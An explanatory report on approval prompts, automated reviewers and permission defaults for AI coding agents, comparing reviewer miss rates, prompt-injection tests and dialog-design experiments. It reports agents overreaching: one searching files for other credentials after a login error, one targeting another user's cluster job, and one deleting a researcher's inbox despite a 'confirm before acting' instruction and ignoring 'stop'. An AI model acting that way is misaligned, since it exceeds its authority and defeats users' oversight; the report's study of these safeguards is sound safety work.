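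Like Claude Code, Cursor, another widely used coding tool, has moved to automated review by default. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), which tracks changes to Cursor's documentation, recorded this default in June. Cursor describes its reviewer and its lists of allowed commands as best-effort guardrails, not hard security boundaries. It also offers a sandbox that restricts which files and network addresses a command can reach.

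Cursor has also used a pre-ticked box to move people to the new mode. In a thread on its forum, *Run mode not respected*, a user complained about an "Enable Auto-review" box in the approval prompt. Clicking "Run" with the box ticked approved the command but also changed the mode for all the user's later work, even if they had chosen a stricter one. Someone replying for Cursor conceded that the prompt wasn't clear enough about consent, and added that Cursor remembers when someone unticks the box. Many people left ticked boxes alone in the cookie experiments, so some of Cursor's users have probably changed mode without meaning to.

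GitHub Copilot in VS Code still starts in a mode that asks for approval. Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* lists the default as "Default approvals", which shows confirmation dialogs where the settings require them. In April, GitHub (2026) listed two looser levels, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot. Techzine later reported that VS Code 1.124 had enabled Autopilot "by default", but this seems to mean that everyone can now select it, since users still set their own starting level. Enterprise administrators can also stop Copilot from skipping prompts, according to GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026).

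| Tool | How a session starts |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Automated review |
| Cursor | Automated review |
| Codex | Sandbox, with prompts to the user for actions outside it |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Prompts to the user where the settings require them |

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's main evidence from real work is a comparison of flagged sessions from May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manual sessions and 2.4% of the automated ones. At the time, people still had to choose automated review, and all the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

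The model that graded the sessions scored harm from 0 (a reversible local change, such as overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company). The two percentages include only harm scored 7 or higher, but the gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The selection makes these percentages hard to interpret, because they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged as well as how many harmful ones there were. Suppose that each mode had 1,000 sessions, including 6 with serious harm, and that the systems flagged all 6 in each mode. If they flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 automated ones in total, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in automated mode, although the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't say what share of sessions its systems flagged in each mode, so the real difference could be smaller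 or larger than the published one.

People also chose their own mode, so those in manual mode may have differed from those in automatic mode in their skill or the work they were doing. Someone fixing a live database, for example, might have stayed in manual mode because the work was dangerous.

The grading could favour automated review too. In manual mode, a user can read a prompt, decide that an action they hadn't asked for is worth the risk, and click "yes". The grader might then count the action as unrequested. In automated review, a user who wants a blocked action can approve it by describing it in a message, which leaves an explicit request in the record. Anthropic doesn't report how often people agreed with the model's grades.

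Session length, however, probably biases the comparison against automatic mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. If the automated sessions contained more actions, they had more chances to cause harm, so a lower rate of harm per session would be stronger evidence for automatic mode's safety.

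The comparison is some evidence that automated review isn't causing many serious accidents, but only weak evidence that it more than halves them. The staged change of default offered a better test, because Anthropic could compare the change in the rate of serious harm among Team customers in August with the change over the same weeks among Enterprise customers, whose default hadn't yet switched.

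### How often automated review is wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic published a 17% miss rate on real overreach and a 0.4% false-alarm rate for the reviewer. In a test with 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the reviewer missed 5.7%. Anthropic has since changed the reviewer, so these figures are now mostly of historical interest.

Some of those changes followed a two-week test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes attacks Apollo had shared with Anthropic. On attacks Anthropic never saw, the reviewer now caught about half of the ones it had missed before, but it also missed about 2% of the ones it had caught. If it had originally missed 12% of these attacks too, its new miss rate on them would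 be about 8%.

OpenAI has published similar figures for its own reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues report that it refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach and 0.9% of real requests that users had approved. Some of the refusals of approved requests may have been right, since users sometimes approve without looking.

The results are much worse when the user's instructions are vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code in April with AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for maintaining software systems. Each request had a clear goal but left open which resources the agent could touch, how far it could go or how risky the work was. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 81.0% of those that went too far were not blocked (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Part of the reason is that Claude Code sent only 160 of the 253 actions to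 the reviewer. Among those 160, the miss rate was still 70.3% and the false-alarm rate was 31.9%.

On these tasks, the reviewer blocked about 30% of the actions that went too far and 32% of those that didn't, so users could learn almost nothing from its decisions about whether an action was within bounds. Ji and colleagues stress that this doesn't contradict the 17% figure, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. Anthropic has also had months to improve the reviewer since then. But people do give agents vague instructions, such as "clean up old branches".

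| Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March: real overreach and ordinary actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, March: synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | Not measured |
| OpenAI, April: Codex's reviewer | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, April: ambiguous requests, reviewed actions only | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Apollo Research, August: synthetic attacks | 7% | Not reported |
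| Anthropic, August: planted dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |

A more recent independent test measured how whole tasks ended. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the developer survey, gave an agent 682 tasks that would cause harm if it carried them out naively. With Claude Code's automated review, 14.8% of these ended in harm, compared with 19.7% without approval. The agent also finished fewer tasks safely with automated review (44.0%, compared with 57.4% without approval). In another 102 tasks, the harm came from a project's own tool, so the command looked harmless. Of these, 62.7% ended in harm with automated review and 71.6% without approval, a difference that could be due to chance. The reviewer blocked 3.9% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was safe.

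These results probably understate the protection Anthropic's customers get, because the agent and the reviewing model both came from other companies. The runs without approval also used different software around the agent, so the reviewer may not explain the whole difference. A person in manual mode would also struggle to spot a harmful command that looks harmless. When Wu, Chen and colleagues first ran each command in a disposable copy of the workspace and showed the reviewer what it had changed, harm in the 102 tasks fell to 6.9%, with the same agent and reviewing model. People might also do better if they could see a command's effects before answering.

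Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test 72 prompt injection attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with automated review. This is Anthropic's most impressive result, but it is also the weakest evidence about the reviewer, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the same models in bypass mode. The models themselves were resisting nearly all the attacks. In the same test, OpenAI's reviewer reduced the success rate of attacks on Codex from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a new version.

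In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) test the check separately from the agent's choices. For 97 ordinary tasks, they constructed thousands of tool calls, most of them unnecessary for the task, and tested whether five safety systems would allow them. In one example, a user's rent had risen to 1,200, and Claude Code's automated review allowed the correct payment but refused changes to 0 and 0.01. Across the five systems, neither how many attacks succeeded nor how many tasks the agent finished predicted the privileges a system left open. A well-behaved agent can therefore keep the rate of successful attacks low even when the reviewer is permissive.

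### Ten harmful actions under four kinds of checking

Suppose an agent attempts ten harmful actions. The table applies the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers and from Yan's experiment, in which people without a software background approved each action.

| Who checks | Share caught | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (bypass mode) | 0% | 10 |
| A person, at the rate of Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 8.6 |
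| A person, at the rate of Yan's participants | 60% | 4 |
| Automated review, on the testers' commands | 89% | 1.1 |

Only the 13.6% and 89% rates were measured on the same commands. Yan's participants judged plainly worded everyday actions, and overreach was common in the prompts they saw. Nobody has measured how well automated review would handle those actions, or how well Yan's participants would judge a destructive shell command. The ranking can also change with the kind of harm. At the miss rate Ji and colleagues found for ambiguous requests, automated review would let through eight of the ten.

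The figures in the two rows for people also hold only if every harmful action triggers a prompt. If half of those actions ran under standing rules, without a prompt, a person with the testers' catch rate would let 9.3 through, and a person with the catch rate of Yan's participants would let 7 through. So as standing rules replace prompts in manual mode, even people who read their prompts carefully let more harmful actions through.

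Automated review could also lead people to run agents more, which would mean more harmful attempts. To cancel the advantage in the table, an agent in automated review would have to attempt nearly eight times as many harmful actions as one supervised at the testers' rate, or 3.6 times as many as one supervised at the rate of Yan's participants. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted automated review proposed about 25% more code changes. That difference is far below either multiple, and some of it may exist because productive users were more likely to adopt automated review.

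The new default doesn't help sessions that still start in bypass mode. Suppose a quarter of sessions start there, as in June, the rest run in manual mode with the testers' catch rate, and agents attempt harmful actions equally often in both. About nine of every ten harmful actions would get through. Moving only the manual sessions to automated review would cut this to 3.3 in ten, 2.5 of them from bypass sessions. Persuading people to leave bypass mode could then prevent more harm than improving the reviewer further, except where people already run the agent in isolation.

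### The case for each default

A default matters most to people who never change it, and many of them probably don't study each command either. For them, automated review is likely to be safer than manual mode. It also gives people who are tired of prompts a better option than bypass mode. An engineer at Gusto, a payroll and benefits company, told Vorwerck that he had wanted the speed of bypass mode without the risk.

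Anthropic's customer stories are less useful as evidence that the reviewer blocks the right things. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a refusal, which Anthropic presents as a sign that the reviewer is effective. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, sessions of only about 26 actions would produce the same result even if every action were harmless. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that can work for longer without stopping.

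Manual mode still has advantages for people who use it carefully. They know what they meant by a vague request, and the action doesn't go ahead if they leave the prompt unanswered. Anthropic accepts much of this, warning in its documentation that automated review "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. In the August announcement, it also advises people to check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

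Some of the customers Anthropic features already work this way. The Gusto engineer who wanted the speed of bypass mode switches out of automated review and checks each tool call by hand when an agent works on production systems. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses automated review for all his coding but switches back when the agent reviews a colleague's work on his behalf. Both have to remember to switch, and the evidence on defaults suggests that many people won't. A standing rule that requires a prompt is more dependable because Claude Code still applies such rules in automated review. A manager at Garner Health did something similar by configuring the reviewer not to approve messages to other people.

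An automatic default may also remove the habit of checking. Claude Code returns to prompting after repeated blocks, so the person may face a difficult decision after hours of not following the work. Pilots whose computers loaded instructions automatically had a similar problem when they needed to take over. New users may be most affected. Anthropic's earlier data showed that people mostly started with manual approval and gave it up as they gained experience, and people who start in automatic mode don't get that practice. Microsoft recommends its default approvals to people who are still learning what the agent does.

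It is unclear how much manual mode got users into the habit of reviewing commands, though. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, so at least within a session, they may have mostly practiced clicking "yes". Nobody seems to have tested whether people who learn in manual mode later judge dangerous commands better than people who learn in automated review.

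## Which prompt designs make people choose more carefully?

The best-tested way to make people notice what they are approving is to require them to interact with the important detail before they can continue. Other designs make the safe answer easier to choose, explain the consequences, or remove the need to ask. Most of the experiments tested dialogs in older software, so the effect on agent users could be larger or smaller.

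The prompt from Anthropic's branch-deletion case can illustrate each design. In that prompt, only the command itself (`git push origin --delete`) shows that the branches are on the shared server, and a hurried user can easily miss that detail.

### Handling the important detail

*Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested dialogs that kept the risky button disabled until the user had waited or interacted with the most important line. The researchers asked people to review three online games. They secretly ran the third game's website, which seemed to need extra software. An imitation Windows dialog asked whether to install it and named the publisher as either "Microsoft" or "Miicr0s0ft". The dialog had 12 versions, three of which appear in the table, and 2,277 people each saw one.

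| Dialog | Installed the real program | Installed the fake | Installed the fake and couldn't identify its publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63% | 61% | 51% |
| Move the mouse across the publisher's name | 56% | 36% | 26% |
| Retype the publisher's name | 60% | 32% | 8% |

With the standard dialog, people installed the fake program almost as often as the real one. Making people retype the name roughly halved installations of the fake program and barely affected installations of the real one. The improvement from the mouse movement alone wasn't statistically significant. But of the 31 people who retyped the fake name and still installed the program, 23 could pick that name from a list afterwards, so they had apparently seen the odd spelling. In pilot tests, people who saw the odd spelling and went ahead often said their antivirus software made them feel safe.

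In a second experiment, people saw a request either to store a website cookie or to open every file on the computer. Requiring people to retype the permission cut approvals of the dangerous request from 51% to 7%, but it also cut approvals of the harmless one from 57% to 23%. The retyping groups had only about 30 people each, so these figures are rough. Lengthening a forced delay from 5 to 10 seconds reduced approvals of both requests, with no sign that people got better at telling them apart. A delay on every agent prompt might have the same effect.

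In the third experiment, people repeatedly clicked "yes" on the same dialog until one line changed to tell them to press "no". Among those who had to wait or interact with the line, between 44% and 74% pressed "no" the first time, compared with at most 20% of those who had to do neither. Bright colours on the important line had worked fairly well in the first experiment but made little difference after this much repetition.

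A follow-up study, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), found that two designs that made people interact with the line worked as well after many repetitions as after few. *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) repeated part of that experiment and got a less encouraging result. The table shows how many people noticed the change the first time.

| Dialogs seen before the change | Standard, 2014 | Standard, 2019 | Mouse movement, 2014 | Mouse movement, 2019 |
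|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

In the replication, the effect of the mouse movement faded, but after 20 dialogs it still more than doubled the share of people who noticed. It also slowed people down, with a median response time of 4.7 seconds by the twentieth dialog, compared with 2.0 seconds for the standard dialog.

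Busse and colleagues then tested whether people take more care when they have something to lose. Participants in two of the three groups could earn up to 50 cents by opening messages signed by the University of Bonn, but lost all their earnings if they opened one signed "Unknown". The incentive reduced the share of wrong choices by 12 to 14 percentage points. This result supports the idea that Anthropic's testers would have done better on their own projects, although losing 50 cents is much less serious than losing a month of work.

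For the branch deletion, retyping would mean that the "Delete" button stayed disabled until the user typed "shared server". Bravo-Lillo and colleagues expected retyping to annoy users and suggested it for cases where a mistake would be particularly severe, so using it for every shell command would be excessive.

### Changing dialogs and checking the answers

José Brustoloni and Ricardo Villamarín-Salomón proposed two more remedies in *Improving security decisions with polymorphic and audited dialogs* (2007). A polymorphic dialog changes each time it appears, for instance by shuffling the answer options, so that users can't click the usual spot out of habit. An audited dialog warns users that someone will check their answers.

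*Improving Computer-System Security with Polymorphic Warning Dialogs and Security-Conditioning Applications* (Villamarín Salomón, 2009) tested warning dialogs that varied and asked questions, such as whether the user knew the sender. Participants played an office worker, and each received ten emails with attachments, two needed for the job and eight suspicious. With an ordinary email program, 13 people opened 79% of the suspicious attachments. With the varying dialogs, they opened 52%. They still opened nearly all the attachments they needed and took no longer overall.

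Seven other people used audited dialogs with penalties. Opening a suspicious attachment locked them out of their email for three minutes the first time and six minutes after that. From the third time on, they also lost a dollar of their pay. The share of suspicious attachments they opened fell from 66% to 27%.

Both results probably overstate the benefit. Everyone used the ordinary program first, and Villamarín Salomón excluded people who had opened fewer than half of the suspicious attachments in that round. People selected for doing badly once tend to do better the next time, even if nothing has changed. Because the changing dialogs combined shuffled answers with a delay and guidance, the experiment can't show which of these helped. Participants started opening fewer suspicious attachments only after accepting about three of them, which suggests that they were learning how much effort accepting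 one took rather than reading more carefully from the start.

People disliked the penalties, and some thought them unfair. They rated their willingness to recommend the system to a friend at 1.9 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for the changing dialogs alone. A third version that gave praise and small prizes for good decisions scored 3.4 and reduced risky choices more than the penalties did. Its effect lasted through several weeks in which participants used only ordinary software. These comparisons involve very few people, but they suggest that an employer who wants to check approvals should start with rewards.

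A company could try this with agents by occasionally showing employees a harmless test prompt that looks dangerous and immediately telling them whether they answered well. The tests would also make dangerous-looking requests less rare, which should make the truly dangerous ones easier to catch. This extrapolates from email, though, and employees who expect tests might assume that any alarming prompt is a test.

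### Making the safe answer easier

Google's redesign of Chrome's certificate warning changed users' behavior much more than their understanding. The new version had a prominent "Back to safety" button and hid the link for continuing behind "Advanced", as SecurityWeek describes. In a field experiment, 58.3% of users turned back at this warning, compared with 30.9% at the old one, according to slides by Adrienne Porter Felt, who worked on the redesign. Only 32.1% turned back at another new version, and Felt concluded that steering people visually can work where text fails.

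The improvement carried over to everyday use, where the share of people who heeded the warning rose from 37% to 62% after the release, according to Help Net Security's *Browser security warning redesigned with partial success*. But users understood the danger little better than before, even though Google had simplified the wording from an eleventh-grade to a sixth-grade reading level, according to eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings*.

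Turning back unnecessarily in a browser usually does little harm. Needlessly refusing an agent's action is more disruptive, because most prompts concern actions the task needs. Suppose that steering users towards "no" raised the refusal rate by the same amount for harmful and harmless actions. If 1% of prompts were harmful, there would be 99 needless refusals for every additional harmful action stopped. If a reviewing model had filtered the prompts so that two thirds were harmful, there would be one needless refusal for every two additional harmful actions stopped. Steering towards "no" therefore makes sense for prompts that a reviewer has flagged, but not for every prompt in manual mode.

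The branch-deletion prompt could highlight a "Delete only my local branches" button, show "Delete from the shared server" in plain text underneath, and remove "Don't ask again". The highlighted option is safe and, unlike Chrome's "Back to safety" button, lets the work continue. But a tool can offer such an option only if it can work out a safe alternative, and the browser experiment doesn't show how often that would be possible.

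Another drawback of the design is that some people may not notice the "Advanced" button, which worried Google's researchers. An agent's user who can't find how to approve a necessary action may look for the setting that turns prompts off.

### Explaining what will happen

The prompt could also describe the command's effect: "Delete 12 branches from the shared server. Three contain other people's work." The server is much harder to overlook here than in the command itself. Someone who can't read shell commands may need a description like this to make an informed choice.

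Better explanations don't reliably lead to better decisions, though. In *Improving Computer Security Dialogs* (2011), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues showed 733 people existing and redesigned warnings in low-risk and high-risk situations. Some of the redesigned warnings improved people's understanding and increased their motivation to take the safest action. But the researchers couldn't show that people responded differently to high and low risks, so the warnings may have made people more careful regardless of the risk.

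Shorter wording gave a more promising result in the Microsoft experiment. One version shortened the answers to "install the software" and "cancel the installation" and moved the advice elsewhere in the dialog. In this version, 77% of people installed the real program and 48% installed the fake, a much wider gap than with the standard dialog. However, 41 of the 47 people who installed the fake couldn't identify its publisher afterwards. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues considered this version relatively weak and didn't test it again.

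The closest evidence from studies of agents is mixed. Yan's participants did fairly well with plainly worded prompts, but nobody compared those with technical ones. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, a clearer display didn't help people catch more wrong answers, and people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it when they had seen the clearer display. An explanation can therefore raise people's trust without helping them decide what to refuse.

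The source of the explanation also matters. If the agent has wrongly classified the branches as abandoned, it may describe the command as "Remove abandoned branches", which would make the mistake sound reasonable. An ordinary program can look up the number of branches, where they are and who last changed them. Those facts don't depend on the agent's assessment, and the user can compare them with the request.

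### Asking the user first

People may check a machine's advice more carefully if they have to think before they see it. *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 2021) tested this by asking 199 people to choose ingredient substitutions to reduce the carbohydrates in meals, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to either make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or click to see it.

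People were less likely to follow wrong suggestions with these forced pauses than with an explanation alone. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the pauses may be least useful to the people who most need help.

Before showing the branch deletion command, the tool could ask, "Where do you want branches deleted?" and offer the answers "this computer" and "the shared server." A user who meant only the laptop would choose "this computer," and an ordinary program could then block the deletion on the server. This design relies on users knowing what they meant.

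Buçinca's experiment was about meal advice, not permission to act, so it supports this design only indirectly. Asking before every command would also be tiresome, so the design would fit best where the request is ambiguous and the possible harm is serious. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

### Isolating the agent

A tool can skip the prompts for commands that stay inside a sandbox. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing had cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84% in internal use. Unlike the dialog experiments, this result comes from an agent in real work, but it measures only the number of prompts and doesn't show whether sandboxing reduced harm.

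Suppose a user would otherwise see 1,000 prompts, 10 of them about harmful actions. A sandbox that cuts prompts by 84% leaves 160. If all 10 harmful actions still trigger a prompt, they account for about 6% of prompts instead of 1%, which should make them easier to spot. If the sandbox removes harmful and harmless prompts in equal proportion, the share stays at 1%, and about eight harmful actions run without a prompt. That is safe only if the sandbox contains the damage, and an agent confined to a project folder can still ruin the project.

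People may not refuse more of the remaining prompts even when those prompts are more often justified, as Yan found. Isolating the agent can also make users less careful. Of the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, and some interviewees paid less attention there. This is reasonable for actions inside the sandbox but risky for a request to leave it. One interviewee's agent asked to delete the computer's C drive despite running in a confined environment.

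A sandbox's main advantage is that it works even when the user isn't paying attention. But it would do little to prevent the branch deletion, because the deletion happens on a server that the agent has permission to change. The equivalent protection there is an account that can upload branches but not delete them. The same applies to email and payments, because a sandbox on the laptop can't limit what the agent does with an account it is allowed to use.

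### Undo in place of confirmation

If a tool can reliably reverse an action, it may not need to ask the user first. Before deleting the branches, the tool could save a copy of each one. After deleting them, it would show "12 branches deleted from the shared server" with an "Undo" button. The user can see the result and no longer has to predict what a command will do.

Undo has drawbacks too. Someone has to notice the mistake while the copy still exists, and people often overlook faults in finished work. Colleagues may also run into problems before someone restores the branches. The tool has to make the copy itself and check that it can be restored, because an "Undo" button that fails is worse than a prompt.

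When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that were bounded, observable or reversible. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts show whether and how an action can be rolled back, with stronger warnings or an extra confirmation when it can't. They based this on interviews and a survey, and didn't test whether such prompts or an undo button prevent harm.

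Some actions can only be partly repaired:

| Action | What may be possible | What can't be taken back |
|---|---|---|
| Sending an email | Cancelling it during a short delay before it leaves | What the recipient has already read |
| Publishing a password | Changing the password | Anything an intruder did before the change |
| Sharing private data | Asking the recipient to delete it | The disclosure |
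| Making a payment | Getting a refund, if the seller or bank agrees | Fees, or money that nobody will return |
| Deleting the only copy of a file | Recovering it with special software, sometimes | Whatever the computer has overwritten |

Whether an action can be undone depends on the circumstances as well as the command. Deleting a file is easy to reverse if git has a saved version, but may be impossible to reverse if the user created the file that morning. A tool therefore has to check for a copy before either prompting the user or going ahead. Reading a file can also do lasting harm. If the agent reads a password and sends it to an outside service, restoring the file doesn't undo the leak.

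A tool could run the actions it can reverse and offer an undo button, but prompt the user before sending, publishing, paying or permanently deleting. For the most serious of these actions, the user would have to retype the important detail. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, so these prompts could be rare, though the tool would sometimes misclassify an action. The prompts should also look different from routine notifications, because people who have learned to ignore one kind of message may ignore others that resemble it.

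Sorting by importance would also match what many developers say they want. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

### Does stricter prompting drive people away?

People who find prompts too annoying may switch them off, as many Claude Code users did under the old manual default. None of the dialog experiments could measure this because participants had no permanent setting to change, so a design that works well in a ten-minute study could still do harm over a year of use.

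This objection is weaker the more a design helps. In Busse and colleagues' replication, 15% of people noticed the change after 20 standard dialogs and 37% with the mouse movement. If agent users caught harmful actions at those rates, and anyone who switched prompts off caught none, the stricter design would prevent more harm unless it led about 60% of users to switch prompts off. But if a design raised the catch rate only from 60% to 70%, the benefit would disappear once one user in seven switched prompts off.

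Both calculations assume that the people who leave run their agents as much as everyone else. Heavy users see the most prompts and have the most reason to leave, so the real margin is probably smaller. The margin is larger if the people who leave switch to automated review instead of bypass mode, because they still have some protection.

The objection is much weaker if the tool uses the stricter design less often. In the replication, the mouse movement added about 2.7 seconds per dialog. By OpenAI's figures, a Codex user in manual mode sees 72 prompts in 1,000 actions, so the movement would add more than three minutes. Requiring it only for the roughly 8 in 1,000 actions that can't be undone would add about 22 seconds.

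## How should a model behave when it asks a person to choose?

Some approval prompts appear because a rule or permission mode requires them. A model can also pause to ask a question when nothing requires it to. It then writes the question and the options, sets their order, and may mark one as recommended. In the branch-deletion case, it might have offered "Delete all 12 old branches (recommended)", "Delete only those older than a year" and "Cancel". A user who wanted to delete branches only on the laptop wouldn't find that option in the list.

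### How the question can tilt the answer

An option that comes first or carries a "recommended" label works somewhat like a default, because a hurried user can take it without comparing the others. In Farronato and colleagues' cookie experiment, the order of the buttons had little effect compared with hiding one of them, so position alone may not matter much. The label probably matters more, since Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults work better when they look like advice. The people in those experiments weren't answering a model's question about their own files, so the effects could be larger or smaller in that setting.

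If the cookie result carries over to agent prompts, which options a model leaves out matters more than how it orders the rest. Unlike a web designer who hides an option on purpose, a model can leave one out by accident. Adding "Something else" to every list would help a little, but the user would still have to notice what is missing.

A recommendation to go ahead also comes from the same reading of the task as the action itself. Suppose an agent misreads one request in 100 and recommends going ahead every time. Its advice is right 99% of the time, so the user has good reason to trust it, but a user who always follows it will never catch a misreading. Recommendations make more sense when the model knows more than the user, for instance about which of two software packages is better maintained, but only the user knows whether they meant the shared server.

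Reviewers can also accept a fluent reason instead of checking, which is why Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its reviewing model. When the reviewer could see the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls, it did worse on the test of real overreach. Anthropic thinks the agent's framing influenced the decision, and that a shorter record is easier to read. A version that saw only the tool calls missed the least overreach, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, so the reviewer evidently needs to see the user's messages.

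That test involved a model, and it added the messages and the tool results together, so it doesn't show how much reasons alone sway people. But people do seem vulnerable, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants were when a reasonable-looking process led to a wrong answer.

Neutral wording alone does not stop people from approving overreach. Yan deliberately wrote prompts that described each action without recommending approval, and participants who judged every action still approved 40% of the overreaching ones. No group saw recommendations, so it is unknown how much worse participants would have done with them.

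### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

In an earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, an agent and its user first agree on a scope: which goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must pause. Before booking a business trip to London, for example, the agent proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. It must then ask before going outside the scope, even if it thinks doing so would help the user. OpenAI also warned against scopes so narrow that people have to confirm trivial actions, since this could teach them to confirm everything.

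Under the same version, an agent should prefer actions that it can easily undo on its own. Before an irreversible action, it might save a backup or do a trial run. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails and unsubscribe from unread newsletters, it should offer to archive the emails instead and show the list of newsletters before unsubscribing. It should also lean towards asking when an instruction doesn't fit the user's apparent aim, when the message may contain a slip such as a missing "not", or when it is unclear who wrote the instruction.

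OpenAI replaced that text on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the London example is still there, with the same budget and deadline. Another example shows that a sweeping instruction doesn't authorise every act that would fulfil it. A user tells the agent to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, and the agent learns that only bereaved travellers are exempt. It may not invent a death in the family, and has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

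Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI's guidance on side effects is now clearer about authorisation and trade-offs. OpenAI has moved this guidance from the root level, which users can't override, to the user level, which they can. The blogger thezvi regrets the move in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, although Opus, an Anthropic model, classed the change as making no practical difference. The change could matter if an agent took a remark like "don't worry about side effects" as permission for everything that followed.

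Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous and not to assume too much about what the user "really" wants. If the user asks it to fix one bug and it notices others, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. They also say that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, so an unnecessary question has a downside. But they accept that fixed rules make more sense where errors are serious enough that behaviour has to be predictable. Permanent deletions and payments seem to be such cases.

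Models don't always meet these aims. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, and Askell and Carlsmith make a similar admission about Claude. Anthropic's log of agent errors includes some that one question would have prevented. After a login error, one agent searched through files for other credentials instead of asking for access. In another case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a shared computer cluster, though that job could have belonged to someone else.

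An agent may fail to ask because it doesn't detect that it is guessing. Tang and colleagues' test was more encouraging, because OpenAI's Operator stopped to ask on every manipulative website where it didn't avoid the trick on its own. But the people supervising it still fell for nearly half of those tricks, so asking at the right moment doesn't guarantee a good answer.

### An instruction to ask is not a limit

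Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. Yan concludes that an instruction in ordinary language isn't necessarily an enforced boundary, and that a person may intervene too late.

An instruction to "confirm before acting" works only if the model follows it. The model reads it as text, along with everything else in the session, and has to apply it again before each deletion. The program that carries out tool calls doesn't enforce the instruction, so it will run a deletion even if the model never asked the user to confirm it. Typing "stop" has the same weakness, because the model has to read the word and obey it.

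An enforced limit doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. The program could hold every deletion until the user clicked a button, or the email account could let the agent read and archive messages but not delete them. A real stop button would end the program or cut off its access.

Even a model that nearly always follows an instruction to ask before acting can't be relied on to ask every time when there are many actions. Suppose it asks before 99% of deletions and has 200 messages to delete. If each failure is independent, the chance that it asks every time is only about 13%. Failures probably come in runs, though, since a model that has stopped following an instruction will keep ignoring it. The chance of a session with no failures is then higher than 13%, but a session that does go wrong can delete much of the inbox without asking.

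Consumer products now combine required checks with instructions to the model, and users may not know which they are relying on. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* gives advice on dots, OpenAI's assistants that work between conversations. Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet require the user's approval and a biometric check, while the seven rules, such as drafting emails but never sending them, are instructions to the dot. A dot can also make approved purchases with payment methods saved on shops' websites, so Tom's Guide sensibly recommends a spending rule that covers every payment method, although that rule is also only an instruction.

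*What we learned building the UK’s first agentic bank payment* (2026), by the payments company GoCardless, describes a charity donation that a donor arranged by chatting with an agent. The agent didn't collect the donor's consent itself. When the donor was ready, it opened a secure form hosted by GoCardless, where the donor entered and confirmed the details. The agent received only status updates, such as that the donor had confirmed. GoCardless chose this design because it couldn't guarantee that a model would always show the right disclosures or record consent correctly.

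GoCardless staff tried to break the agent in almost 400 conversations, and it declined or steered back to donations every time. Even if those attempts were typical of real attacks, no failures in 400 conversations would still be compatible with a failure rate of about one in 130. That risk is a good reason for a company that takes money from bank accounts to keep the form. People may not read the form, though, so the wording of a question still matters.

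### What the question should contain

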